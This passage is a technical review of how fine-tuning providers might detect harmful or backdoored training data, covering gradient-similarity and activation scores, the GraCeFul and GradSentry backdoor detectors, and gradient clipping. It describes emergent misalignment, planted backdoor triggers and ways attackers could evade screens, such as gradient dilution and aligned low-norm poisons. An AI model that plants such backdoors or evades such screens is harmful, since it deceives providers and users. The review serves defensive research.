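Reddy and colleagues tested the method on data with no openly harmful content. Such data can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues, who first described the effect, trained models to write code with security flaws and found that the models also gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. This kind of upload is hard for a content filter to catch because the examples are ordinary programming tasks with flawed solutions.

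Reddy and colleagues took a Qwen model and a Mistral model already fine-tuned on insecure code, asked them questions unrelated to programming, and collected their harmful answers. They then scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by each example's average gradient similarity to those answers. If the gradients reveal the link between the code and the harmful answers, the insecure examples should score higher.

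| AUC | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on insecure code | 0.604 | 0.865 |
| Before fine-tuning | 0.552 | 0.431 |

Mistral's score of 0.865 is striking because a careless file permission has no obvious connection to advice to rob a bank. However, a provider screening files at upload would have to use the model as it was before fine-tuning. With that model, the Qwen score was barely better than chance, and the Mistral score was worse than chance, meaning that secure code tended to look more suspicious than insecure code. Even these results relied on harmful answers from the misaligned models, which a provider would not have when the file arrived.

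An AUC of 0.552 is of little practical use. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of secure examples would catch about 1.6% of insecure ones. With an AUC of 0.865, it would catch about 22%. Averaging scores over a whole file would make a small difference easier to detect, but only if the provider knew the normal score for harmless code of the same type. For Mistral, the average would also have made insecure code look safer than secure code.

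Detection remained weak in larger models. In untuned Qwen coding models, the AUC rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion. The signal seems to appear mostly after a model has learned the bad behaviour. By then a provider could detect the behaviour by questioning the model directly, and the gradients would mainly help identify which data to remove.

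### SafeTulu: removing a fifth of a dataset

Reddy and colleagues had more success with general training data. They started with Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples for turning a language model into an assistant. They removed the 20% with the highest SimpleLoRIF scores, called the remainder SafeTulu, and trained several models on it. For comparison, they trained the same models on all of Tulu 3 and on versions with a different 20% removed. For one version, they used another language model, Qwen3-8B, to rate the safety of each example's text and dropped the worst-rated fifth. For another, they chose which examples to remove using He and colleagues' two-anchor score.

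They then attacked the models with GCG, which uses a model's weights to search for a string of characters that makes the model comply with a harmful request. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
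| Content judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Two-anchor score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu did best on all four models. On Qwen3 1.7B, the improvement was 10.7 percentage points, or about 22% in relative terms. SafeTulu also did best against ActorBreaker, an attack that starts with innocent questions and moves towards a harmful request over several turns. The gains were smaller, though (from 43.0% to 36.3% on Qwen3 1.7B). Scores on tests of general knowledge, coding and maths mostly stayed close to those of the models trained on the full dataset.

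SimpleLoRIF's advantage over the content judge is less impressive than it looks. The judge scored examples in whole numbers from 0 to 5, and Reddy and colleagues broke ties at random. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different subsets, including maths, code and tables. Such even rates suggest that the judge rated nearly all of this material equally safe and that random choice filled most of its quota. If so, the judge singled out only about 5% of the dataset. When the researchers varied the amount removed for Llama 3.2 1B, the judge did best at 10%, with an attack success rate of 35.0%. SimpleLoRIF's rate at 10% was 33.7%, a difference well within the noise. SimpleLoRIF's advantage came from removing another 10% that the judge could not identify.

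Removing still more data was counterproductive. At 40%, the success rate for SimpleLoRIF rose to 39.0%, slightly above the rate for the full dataset. One likely reason is that the score also flags useful safety data. Tulu 3 includes two collections that teach models to respond safely to harmful prompts, and SimpleLoRIF removed 39.4% of one, WildJailbreak, and 41.0% of the other, WildGuardMix. Both figures are about twice its overall removal rate. One removed example printed in the paper is a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. A refusal shares its topic with the unsafe answers in the reference set, and SimpleLoRIF has no safe anchor to cancel out that similarity.

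A fine-tuning service faces a rather different problem. Reddy and colleagues were cleaning a large mixed dataset in which no one had planted anything, and they could accept losing a fifth of it. They had no labels for which examples were damaging, so they could not measure recall or the false positive rate. A fixed quota applied to each upload would also have the drawback of Bach and colleagues' filter, since the provider would still train on 80% of an entirely harmful file.

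### Screening one model's data with another model's gradients

SafeTulu depended on transfer between models. Reddy et al. computed all the gradients on Qwen3-0.6B, yet the filtered data also helped Llama and Olmo models, including one with 8 billion parameters. He et al. had found something similar when they fine-tuned other models on Alpaca examples selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The effect was weaker than on Llama-2-7B-Chat itself but still substantial. The attack success rate was 43.3% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 25.9% with random examples, and 48.8% for Gemma-7B, compared with 34.2%.

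The insecure-code test gave much less consistent results. When the misaligned Mistral model scored the code against harmful answers written by the misaligned Qwen model, the AUC fell only slightly, from 0.865 to 0.832. In the reverse direction it fell from 0.604 to 0.247, which means the score ranked most pairs the wrong way round. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUC to 0.753, but a provider would need labelled examples to know that it should do this.

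Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and general misbehaviour is less direct than the link between ordinary instruction data and weakened refusals, and is therefore more specific to the model. A provider might use a small model for a first check on common kinds of data, which would take less compute, but it would still need to confirm the result on the model it planned to train.

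### Cosine or dot product

A dot product depends on the length of the gradients as well as their direction, so it has the same length problems as a size-based screen. Suppose one example has a gradient norm of 10 and a cosine of 0.02 with the unsafe gradient, and another has a norm of 1 and a cosine of 0.15. If the unsafe gradient has length 1, their dot products are 0.20 and 0.15, so the first example ranks higher even though its gradient is almost at right angles to the unsafe gradient.

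Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared the two measures directly in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for methods that trace model behaviour to training data. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and tested how highly each method ranked them. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flagged examples that are unsafe. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score less than 0.01 here. In a harder version, the harmless data also included safe responses to toxic prompts, such as refusals.

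| Method | Ordinary harmless data | With safe responses to toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.371 | 0.234 |
| Gradient cosine, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Hidden-state cosine, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard, a text classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

Cosine also beat the dot product in both versions on the two smaller models. It has another advantage against attackers, who cannot lower a cosine just by shortening the gradient. Renormalized influence, a defence from the poisoning literature, ignores gradient length for a similar reason.

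The harder version shows the same weakness as SafeTulu's removal of refusals. All three similarity scores in the table lost much of their accuracy when the data contained safe answers to unsafe prompts, while WildGuard was almost unaffected. GradSafe, a gradient-based detector that uses only safety-critical parameters, also changed little, but its score was a mediocre 0.546. Jiao and colleagues found that the methods that lost accuracy flagged many of the safe answers because they resembled unsafe ones in style. A customer training a support assistant to turn away abusive messages might upload this kind of data. For openly unsafe text, a good classifier is more reliable and costs less to run.

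### Activations as an alternative

The hidden-state score in Jiao and colleagues' test uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads text. Activations require only a forward pass, so they take less compute than gradients, but they describe how the model represents an example, not how training on it would change the model.

He et al. had compared gradients with hidden states and preferred gradients. Selecting examples by hidden-state similarity to harmful answers worked slightly better than gradient selection on Alpaca (71.0% versus 66.5%) but worse on Dolly (31.8% versus 53.3%), and on GSM8K it ranked the data backwards. But their hidden-state method used only harmful answers, and the gradient method had also failed without a safe anchor.

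Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, added the missing subtraction. They took 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and averaged the activations h for each kind of answer at one layer:

v = mean h(harmful answers) − mean h(refusals)

They call v the compliance direction and choose the layer where it best separates the two kinds of answer. An example's score is how far along v its answer lies from the model's own likely response to the prompt. To avoid generating that response for every example, they approximate it with the activation at the end of the prompt.

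Zhang and colleagues also tested DataShield as a filter. They sampled 10,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest scores and trained on the rest. They compared it with rival methods including LARF, from *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, which compares activations at especially safety-sensitive layers. The table shows attack success rates on DirectHarm4, a benchmark of direct harmful requests.

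| Filter | Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.0% | 11.0% | 12.8% | 9.5% |
| No filter | 61.8% | 80.5% | 23.8% | 61.8% |
| Two-anchor gradient score | 52.0% | 71.5% | 17.8% | 60.3% |
| LARF | 39.5% | 50.3% | 15.0% | 34.8% |
| DataShield | 32.5% | 47.0% | 14.3% | 26.8% |

Both activation methods clearly beat the gradient score. The published results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly are harder to interpret because they contain identical rows, probably from a copying error. Even DataShield left Llama-3.1-8B with about three to four times its original attack success rate. Removing a fifth of the data is not enough when much of the rest also weakens refusals.

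A separate test casts doubt on whether the two-anchor score can identify safe examples. Zhang and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 Dolly examples that the score rated safest. The attack success rates on DirectHarm4 were 55.5% for Llama-3-8B, 31.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and 46.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training on 1,000 random examples gave lower rates on all three models, at 37.0%, 21.5% and 26.8%. The examples that DataShield rated safest gave rates of 2.0%, 3.3% and 10.2%.

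Reference answers are another source of error, because most words in an unsafe answer are harmless. A recipe for a poison contains words like "the", "then" and "stir", which affect its activations and gradients just as the dangerous parts do. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* proposes reducing the effect of these neutral tokens, and reports better detection of jailbreak data and gender bias. The method works with any representation of the data, including gradients, so it could also improve a gradient screen.

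### Methods that need a harmful output first

The most accurate results come from methods that start from a harmful output the fine-tuned model has already produced. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepT, which looks for the training examples responsible for such an output. It combines the activation at the last token of the prompt with a gradient at the first token of the answer. The gradient is taken with respect to the activations instead of the model's weights, so it describes how the internal state would have to change to produce that answer. RepT then ranks the training examples by their cosine similarity to the harmful output.

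Li and colleagues mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones, and in a separate test put a backdoor in 5% of a 5,000-example dataset. On Llama-2-7B, an average of 99.6% of RepT's top 100 examples were harmful in the first test, and 99.9% carried the backdoor in the second. LESS, the strongest of the parameter-gradient methods they tried, scored 42.5% and 8.5%. Random choice would score 5%, so LESS was only slightly better than chance at finding the backdoored examples.

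The test conditions favoured RepT. The planted harmful examples came from the same dataset as the test prompts, and every backdoor test prompt contained the trigger, so the activations could match on the trigger itself. A provider screening an upload has no fine-tuned model to test, and even after training it would have to guess the trigger to produce the harmful output. RepT is therefore better suited to investigating a problem that a customer or auditor has reported. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* similarly uses a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, to trace a harmful behaviour that appeared in OLMo 2 7B during DPO, a training method that teaches a model to favour one of two answers. Removing the flagged data and retraining reduced the behaviour.

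Two-anchor scoring, SimpleLoRIF as used for SafeTulu, and DataShield can all run before training, because the provider can prepare unsafe answers in advance. But they depend on those answers representing the way the new data does damage. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* gives some reason for caution. It tested removing 10% of a training set with each of several attribution methods, and none beat random removal on most of the behaviours studied. On a mixture of harmless data and data that causes emergent misalignment, a language-model judge did best, followed by a probe.

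None of the experiments with anchor sets, SimpleLoRIF, DATE-LM, RepT or DataShield used an adaptive attacker. Most of the damaging examples were ordinary data that weakened refusals, and the planted ones were not designed to avoid a particular score. To estimate a directional score, an attacker would need a model and a set of unsafe answers. Keeping the provider's own set secret may offer limited protection, since He and colleagues found damaging data for many kinds of harmful request using ten examples from a single category. A substitute set might therefore give a similar ranking, and the transfer results suggest that a substitute model sometimes would too.

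## Screening for backdoors by gradient shape: GraCeFul and GradSentry

Directional screens are poorly suited to detecting backdoors because the provider knows neither the trigger nor the response it produces, and so has no bad answers to compare an upload with. Screens based on gradient shape don't need these reference answers. They look for a pattern that learning a backdoor is supposed to leave in the gradient of each poisoned example.

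*Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset for other people to download. An honest customer of a fine-tuning service could download such a dataset, and screening it would protect both the customer and the provider. A dishonest customer might also plant a backdoor deliberately, to get a model that passes the provider's tests but misbehaves when triggered.

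### GraCeFul: clustering gradients by frequency

A backdoor maps many different prompts to one response, which is a simpler relationship than ordinary question answering. *ProtegoFed* (2026) summarises earlier experiments which found that models learn this mapping faster and that it tends towards low frequencies, meaning slow variation across a set of numbers. Wu and colleagues' method, GraCeFul, therefore looks for backdoors in the frequencies of each example's gradient.

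GraCeFul uses only the gradient for the output layer, which turns the model's last hidden state into a score for every token. In Llama-2-7B, this gradient is a grid of 32,000 tokens by 4,096 hidden dimensions. GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform, used in JPEG compression, which rewrites the grid as a sum of waves. It keeps the lowest-frequency 1/64 of the result and compresses that to 32 numbers per example. It then splits the examples into two clusters by cosine similarity and discards the smaller one. Unlike pixels, tokens in a vocabulary have no natural order, so it is not obvious why slow variation across the grid would be meaningful. The transform may work mainly as compression.

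Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul on four question-answering datasets and three backdoors, with 10% of the examples poisoned. It cut the attack success rate from 82–99% to 0% in all 12 combinations. Recall was at least 98.4% on three datasets and 87–89% on the fourth, WebQA.

Discarding the smaller cluster assumes that the upload contains poisoned examples and that they are the minority. When Wu and colleagues poisoned more than 30% of WebQA, the filtered model's accuracy on clean questions fell sharply. *ProtegoFed* adds that clustering a small or unbalanced set of examples from a single source gives biased results, and customers often upload such sets.

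### GradSentry: scoring each gradient by itself

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed *GradSentry* to avoid clustering. It also starts from each example's output-layer gradient. To save computation, it keeps only the first eighth of the rows and of the columns, which leaves a 4,000-by-512 grid for Llama-2-7B. It then computes the 16 largest singular values, σ_1 to σ_16, which measure how strong each independent pattern in the gradient is. In Zhao and colleagues' measurements, 16 values captured nearly all of the gradient's energy, which is the sum of the squared singular values.

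GradSentry divides each singular value by their total, so that the results add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

p_j = σ_j / (σ_1 + … + σ_16)

H = −Σ_j p_j ln p_j

Entropy measures how evenly a total is divided. Its maximum here is ln 16, or about 2.77, so GradSentry uses H / ln 16, which lies between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues call this the normalised spectral entropy.

Suppose one singular value is 85 and the other 15 are all 1. The total is 100, so the shares are 0.85 and fifteen of 0.01:

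H = −0.85 ln 0.85 − 15 × 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.138 + 0.691 = 0.829

The score is 0.829 / 2.773, or about 0.30. If all 16 singular values are equal, each share is 1/16, H is ln 16, and the score is 1. GradSentry treats a high score as a sign of poison, so it would flag the gradient with equal singular values and keep the concentrated one.

Multiplying a gradient by a constant c multiplies every singular value by c, and the constant cancels:

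cσ_j / (cσ_1 + … + cσ_16) = σ_j / (σ_1 + … + σ_16)

In the first example, dividing the gradient by 100 gives singular values of 0.85 and 0.01, and the score is still 0.30. Shrinking a gradient to pass a norm threshold therefore doesn't help an attacker evade GradSentry. This protection covers only uniform shrinking. Changing an example's text usually affects some tokens' contributions more than others, which can change the gradient's shape as well as its size.

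GradSentry sets its threshold from the scores of the uploaded examples. It fits a smooth curve to their distribution, finds the peaks nearest 0 and 1, and places the threshold at the lowest point between them. If the curve does not have two clear peaks, GradSentry uses a fixed threshold of 0.7. An upload made up entirely of poisoned examples should produce only one peak, near 1, and the fixed threshold would remove most of the upload. GraCeFul would keep the larger of its two clusters from the same upload. However, the best fixed threshold varied by model. It was around 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral but often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia-6.9B.

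### Results on four question-answering datasets

Zhao and colleagues used the same four datasets as GraCeFul, with 3,401 training examples in WebQA and 5,000 in each of the others. They poisoned 10% of each dataset and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B through a small adapter. The four backdoors used different triggers: rare tokens in the question, a fixed sentence, words placed in two parts of the prompt, and a prompt rewritten in a biblical style. All four taught the model to add the same invitation to click a malicious link.

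Across the four backdoors, the table gives the range of attack success without a filter and the average share of removed examples that were clean. The last column comes from a separate test on data with no poisoned examples.

| Dataset | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, GradSentry | Recall | Removed examples that were clean | Examples kept when all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
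| WebQA | 49.8% to 99.0% | 0% | 100% | 44% | 89.4% |
| FreebaseQA | 94.0% to 99.5% | 0% | 100% | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| CoQA | 95.0% to 99.0% | 0% | 100% | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| NQ | 95.9% to 99.1% | 0% | 100% | 4.8% | 99.4% |

Zhao and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall, instead of the share of removed examples that were clean. When recall is 100%, precision equals F1 / (2 − F1). The average F1 on WebQA was 71.4%, so precision was 0.714 / 1.286, or about 56%. Of the roughly 610 examples GradSentry removed, 340 were poisoned and about 270 were clean. Losing the clean examples did little harm, as average accuracy on clean WebQA questions was 40.8%, compared with 41.4% for models trained on the unfiltered data.

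GraCeFul made the opposite errors on WebQA. It missed 35 to 39 of the 340 poisoned examples but removed no clean ones. The attack success rate was still 0%, so GradSentry's higher recall brought no measurable benefit on this dataset.

GradSentry's advantage over GraCeFul is clearer when the upload is heavily poisoned or entirely clean. GradSentry's recall was 100% at every poisoned share Zhao and colleagues tested, from 1% to 90%. Above 50%, its average F1 was 98.8%, while GraCeFul's fell to 50% or less. On entirely clean data, GradSentry kept 97.2% of examples on average and GraCeFul kept 79.4%. GraCeFul kept only 52.5% of clean WebQA because it looks for a cluster to discard even when no examples are poisoned. GradSentry also worked on a sample of FreebaseQA too small for the clustering methods to run on, which matters for a service where customers may upload only 50 examples.

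A provider could not reliably decide whether to reject an upload by counting flagged examples. In the clean versions of the datasets, GradSentry flagged about 362 examples in WebQA, 29 in NQ, and three each in FreebaseQA and CoQA. The WebQA count is higher than the 340 examples planted in the poisoned version of that dataset.

The method is fast because it can compute the gradient for the output layer without passing the error back through the rest of the model. Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, so a 1,000-example upload would take less than a minute.

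Detection depends heavily on the choice of layer. With the automatic threshold, the output layer gave an F1 of 99.8% on FreebaseQA, and several parts of the last block did almost as well. Many parts of the early and middle blocks gave about 18.2%, the score from flagging every example when 10% are poisoned. Zhao and colleagues chose the output layer because a backdoor ultimately changes the model's output. They found similar results when they trained all of the model's parameters, but this adds little evidence about detection, because GradSentry computes its scores before training and the recall and F1 figures were identical.

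### What the entropy may be counting

Zhao and colleagues attribute the high entropy of poisoned examples to their dual purpose. A clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does, so its gradient follows a few established directions. A poisoned example must preserve the ordinary task and also link the trigger to the malicious response, which spreads its gradient over more directions. This explanation is slightly at odds with GraCeFul's premise that a backdoor is a simple mapping.

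The algebra of the output layer suggests a more mundane explanation. In the notation used earlier for the per-example gradient, the output layer's gradient is

G = Σ_l (p_l − t_l) h_lᵀ

where h_l is the hidden state at position l. Each token contributes one pattern, with a strength that depends on how badly the model predicted that token. If training computes the loss only on the answer, as is common, an answer of L tokens has at most L non-zero singular values. For short answers, the score therefore cannot exceed ln L / ln 16. The limit is 0.40 for three tokens and 0.75 for eight.

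The answers in FreebaseQA are usually names or other short facts. The invitation to click a link adds roughly a dozen tokens, most of them unlikely after a trivia answer. The best thresholds for FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ were between about 0.75 and 0.76, close to the limit for an eight-token answer. GradSentry may therefore have separated short answers from longer, less predictable ones, which happened to be poisoned. A comparison with clean answers of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations, but Zhao and colleagues do not report one.

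This would also explain why the type of trigger made so little difference. Changing the trigger alters the prompt, which affects the output-layer gradient only indirectly, while the added text was the same in every attack. The 16 combinations in the table therefore test a wide range of triggers but little variety in responses. Wu and colleagues also define backdoors to include triggers that produce a plain wrong answer, but their experiments, like Zhao and colleagues', used the added link.

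If entropy mostly reflects how many tokens the model predicts badly, GradSentry could wrongly flag long answers from honest customers. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. It compares the gradients of good and poor training data by their effective rank, which is the exponential of the spectral entropy over all the singular values and roughly counts the directions the gradient is spread across. On Qwen2.5-7B, instructions that a reward model rated highly had an average effective rank of 113 in one group of attention weights, compared with 37 for those it rated poorly. Difficult maths problems with detailed reasoning had the highest values, up to 510.

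A screen that removed high-entropy examples might therefore remove some of the most useful data first. The comparison is imperfect because Li's team measured attention layers instead of the output layer and used all the singular values instead of the top 16. Still, a provider has good reason to test GradSentry on essays, code and worked solutions before relying on false positive rates from short factual answers.

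### The dilution test

Zhao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew how GradSentry computes its score, which layer it uses and how it sets the threshold. The attacker kept the trigger and the malicious output unchanged, but added neutral instructions to the prompt and put part of the correct answer before the malicious text. This method, which Zhao and colleagues call gradient dilution, was meant to make the poisoned examples look more like difficult but ordinary ones.

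The tests covered two levels of dilution on each of the four datasets, again with 10% of the examples poisoned. Without a filter, the diluted attacks succeeded between 65.9% and almost 100% of the time. GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all eight tests and reduced the attack success rate to 0%. Its F1 hardly changed, at about 72% on WebQA and at least 97.6% on the other datasets.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the signature is intrinsic to backdoors. They argue that the malicious output dominates the gradient regardless of what surrounds it, and that the attack works only if the trigger remains linked to that output. They write that "any modification that preserves backdoor effectiveness also preserves the detectable gradient signature".

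The test does not support such a general claim. It held the malicious output constant, and Zhao and colleagues themselves say this output makes the gradient distinctive. The dilution may also have been weaker than its name suggests. The extra instructions are in the prompt, so they add no terms to the gradient sum if the loss covers only the answer. The ordinary attack in Wu and colleagues' experiments already kept the whole correct answer before the malicious text. If Zhao and colleagues' ordinary attack did the same, the answers in the diluted examples contained less ordinary text than those in the undiluted ones, because they kept only 50% or 70% of the correct answer.

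A page later, Zhao and colleagues are more careful, acknowledging that a stronger attacker could directly optimise poisoned examples to have low entropy and still produce a working backdoor. They did not test this, and claim robustness only against the dilution attacks they ran. They expect direct optimisation to be much harder, because text consists of discrete tokens and the search would have to work through both the gradient and its singular values. They also point out that the attacker could not succeed by weakening the gradient alone.

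These are reasons to expect the attack to be harder, but they do not show that it is impossible. The intrinsic-signature argument would be convincing if every working backdoor had to produce an unusually even gradient, but the algebra does not require this. The formula for G relates the gradient's shape to the answer's tokens and the model's hidden states, with no separate term for a backdoor. Whether low-entropy poisons that still work exist, and how hard they are to find, is an empirical question that the dilution test does not answer.

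### Data with no trigger and no fixed output

Harmful fine-tuning often involves no backdoor. A file of dangerous requests with compliant answers has no trigger, and every answer can be different. The harmless lists and arithmetic that weakened refusals in He and colleagues' experiments contain no malicious output. GraCeFul and GradSentry were built to detect poisoned examples that share a fixed response, and neither paper tests data that weakens refusals in general.

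It is unclear whether such data would raise or lower the entropy. Qi and colleagues found that a harmful answer produces its largest errors in the first few tokens, where the model would have refused. If three of those tokens dominated the gradient equally and the rest contributed almost nothing, the score would be about 0.40, and the example would look clean. But a long harmful answer also has many smaller errors, which could raise the score. A harmless answer of similar length and difficulty might score just as high.

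The closest evidence comes from the shape of whole training updates. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 100 examples with different shares of harmful data, training a small adapter three times at each share. They measured the evenness of each update by its participation ratio:

(Σσ_i²)² / Σσ_i⁴

This is 1 if a single direction accounts for the whole update and 16 if 16 directions contribute equally. The averages and ranges below cover the three runs at each share.

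| Harmful share | Average participation ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.81 | 3.63 to 3.97 |
| 5% | 3.71 | 3.54 to 3.87 |
| 15% | 3.76 | 3.60 to 3.87 |
| 35% | 3.75 | 3.59 to 3.93 |
| 100% | 3.49 | 3.43 to 3.53 |

The gradient shape hardly changed as the harmful share rose from 0% to 35%. But when Lee and colleagues trained on the same kind of mixture with only 5% harmful examples, the model went from refusing at least 92% of harmful requests to refusing 10% or less. Updates from wholly harmful data were slightly more concentrated than those from harmless data, the opposite of the pattern GradSentry flags.

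Lee and colleagues also built a detector based on evenness and calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tunes of the same model. They wanted it to flag cases where removing the two strongest directions of an update would fail to restore refusals. At a threshold meant to limit false positives to 5%, it flagged only three of 14 such failures, all from an attack designed to spread its update over many directions. The 11 it missed included ten ordinary harmful fine-tunes, whose scores all fell within the harmless range.

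A whole update combines many examples over many training steps, so individual gradients could still contain a signal that is lost in the update. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* reports one result that points towards greater dispersion. Training on the 1,000 examples it ranked as most damaging gave a higher effective rank in the deeper layers than training on the 1,000 it ranked as least damaging. But the rank describes how the fine-tuned models processed harmful instructions, and a provider could measure it only after training the model.

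A screen for general safety loss needs a measure of safety to compare examples against. Even the insecure-code test by Reddy and colleagues, which had no trigger, used harmful answers as a reference. *GradShield* (2026) goes further by estimating how much the model's safety would change if the provider left out a given example. It then sets a threshold without needing to know what share of the upload is harmful. In tests that varied the share of harmful examples and how harmful they were, it reduced attack success while preserving performance on the customer's task. Scoring a dataset takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning, because the provider has to estimate each example's effect on safety instead of looking only at the shape of its gradient.

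## Clipping large gradients, and poisons that do not need them

A provider could train on all the examples instead of filtering them, and limit how far each one moves the model. Clipping does this by shortening any gradient longer than a set limit to that limit. It turns no customer away and needs no reference set. But like a size-based screen, it assumes that harmful examples do their damage through unusually large gradients. Low-norm poisons have gradients no longer than normal, so they would pass a size-based screen, and clipping would shorten their gradients no more than those of ordinary examples.

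### Where the claim about large gradients comes from

The claim that poisons have larger gradients goes back to *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), in which Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues looked for traits common to all poisoning attacks. They ran their tests on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. In one test, they added 100 pictures of dresses overlaid with coats to the training data, still labelled "dress". In another, a simple backdoor, they put a white square on 1% of the pictures and labelled them all "coat".

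The poisons had larger gradients than the clean pictures in both tests. The average gradient of the overlaid pictures also pointed partly against that of the clean ones, with a negative cosine between them. The difference in size was greater when Hong and colleagues retrained a small neural network that had already learned the clean data, because examples that a model already fits have small gradients. This is encouraging for a provider, who also scores uploads on a model that has finished its main training. However, the difference faded for pictures with the white square as the network learned to recognise the square.

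These measurements support a narrower conclusion than later readers drew. Hong and colleagues compared the average poison gradient with the average clean one, but a screen's recall and false positive rate depend on how much the two groups overlap, which averages don't show. The differences were also clearer for stronger poisons, so an attacker could presumably make them fainter by using weaker ones. The same paper lists about ten published attacks as having "high" gradient differences, but Hong and colleagues predicted most of those entries from how each attack works rather than measuring them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a survey from the end of 2020, summarised the finding as a general property of gradients computed on poisoned data.

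### Gradient shaping

Hong and colleagues advised against relying on methods that remove suspicious examples, because these methods have to assume something about the attack, and because an attack can work even when its poisons closely resemble clean data. They instead proposed gradient shaping, meaning any method that reduces the differences in length and direction between gradients before they are used to update the model.

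To test the idea they borrowed DP-SGD, a training method from privacy research. Its original purpose is differential privacy, a guarantee that the finished model reveals little about whether any one record was in the training data. DP-SGD first clips each example's gradient g_i to a limit C:

ḡ_i = g_i · min(1, C / ‖g_i‖)

It then sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC in every direction. Clipping can shorten a gradient but never changes its direction. With C = 1, for example, the gradient (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.

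The defence worked well against a single poison. Hong and colleagues trained a linear model to sort shoppers into 100 types from their purchase records, and attacked it with one poisoned record designed to make the model misclassify one chosen target. The attack succeeded 46.58% of the time without clipping and 9.33% with a clipping limit of 0.1. With that limit, the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy.

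Clipping worked much less well when the attacker could add more poisons. The attack's success rate then stayed above 94% at every clipping limit tested. Tightening the limit from 8 to 0.1 only raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.08 to 5.43. Heavy noise cut the success rate to 7.14%, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues explain that an attacker can make up for shorter gradients by supplying more of them.

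One of their tests is closer to fine-tuning, because the defender trained the original model normally and used clipping and a little noise only when retraining it on the poisoned data. The attack's success rate fell from 46.58% to 17.81% with a single poison, and from 100% to 61.64% with several.

Clipping never reduced the damage from an older attack that tries to lower a model's overall accuracy, and at a limit of 2 the loss of accuracy rose from 17.8% to 21.7%. At its strongest, the attack added 4,320 poisons to 10,800 clean pictures, but the poisons were copies of only three images, one repeated 3,970 times. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic. Exact copies are easy to find, but a customer who writes the whole upload can just as easily write thousands of examples that differ in wording yet push the model the same way.

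### How short gradients add up

Suppose an upload has 950 benign examples with gradients of length 1 and 50 poisoned examples with gradients of length 0.5. A screen that treats larger gradients as more suspicious would rank the 50 poisoned examples as the safest in the file.

Suppose also that the poisoned gradients all point the same way, along a line u. Their sum then has a length of 50 × 0.5 = 25. The benign gradients point in random directions among 10,000 dimensions, so each has a typical component along u of only 1/√10,000 = 0.01, as likely to be negative as positive. Components with random signs mostly cancel, and their sum grows with the square root of their number:

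√950 × 0.01 ≈ 0.3

Along u, the poisons therefore contribute about 80 times as much as the benign examples. The benign gradients add up to a vector of length √950, or about 31, which is longer than the poisons' 25, but it is spread over 10,000 dimensions, so very little of it lies along u.

| Clipping limit | Sum of poisons along u | Typical sum of benign gradients along u |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0.31 |
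| 1 | 25 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.03 |

Clipping never improves the balance between benign and poisoned gradients. A limit of 0.5 makes it worse, because it halves the benign gradients and leaves the poisoned ones unchanged. Noise at ordinary levels has little effect. With C = 0.5 and σ = 1, the noise along u has a typical size of 0.5, while the poisoned gradients sum to 25.

The result assumes that the poisoned gradients are aligned. If they pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would have a length of only about 3.5. The calculation also covers a single training step, and the gradients change as the model learns. Most importantly, it assumes that the benign gradients average to zero along u. If their average cosine with u were −0.026, their sum along u would be about −25 and would cancel the poisoned gradients entirely.

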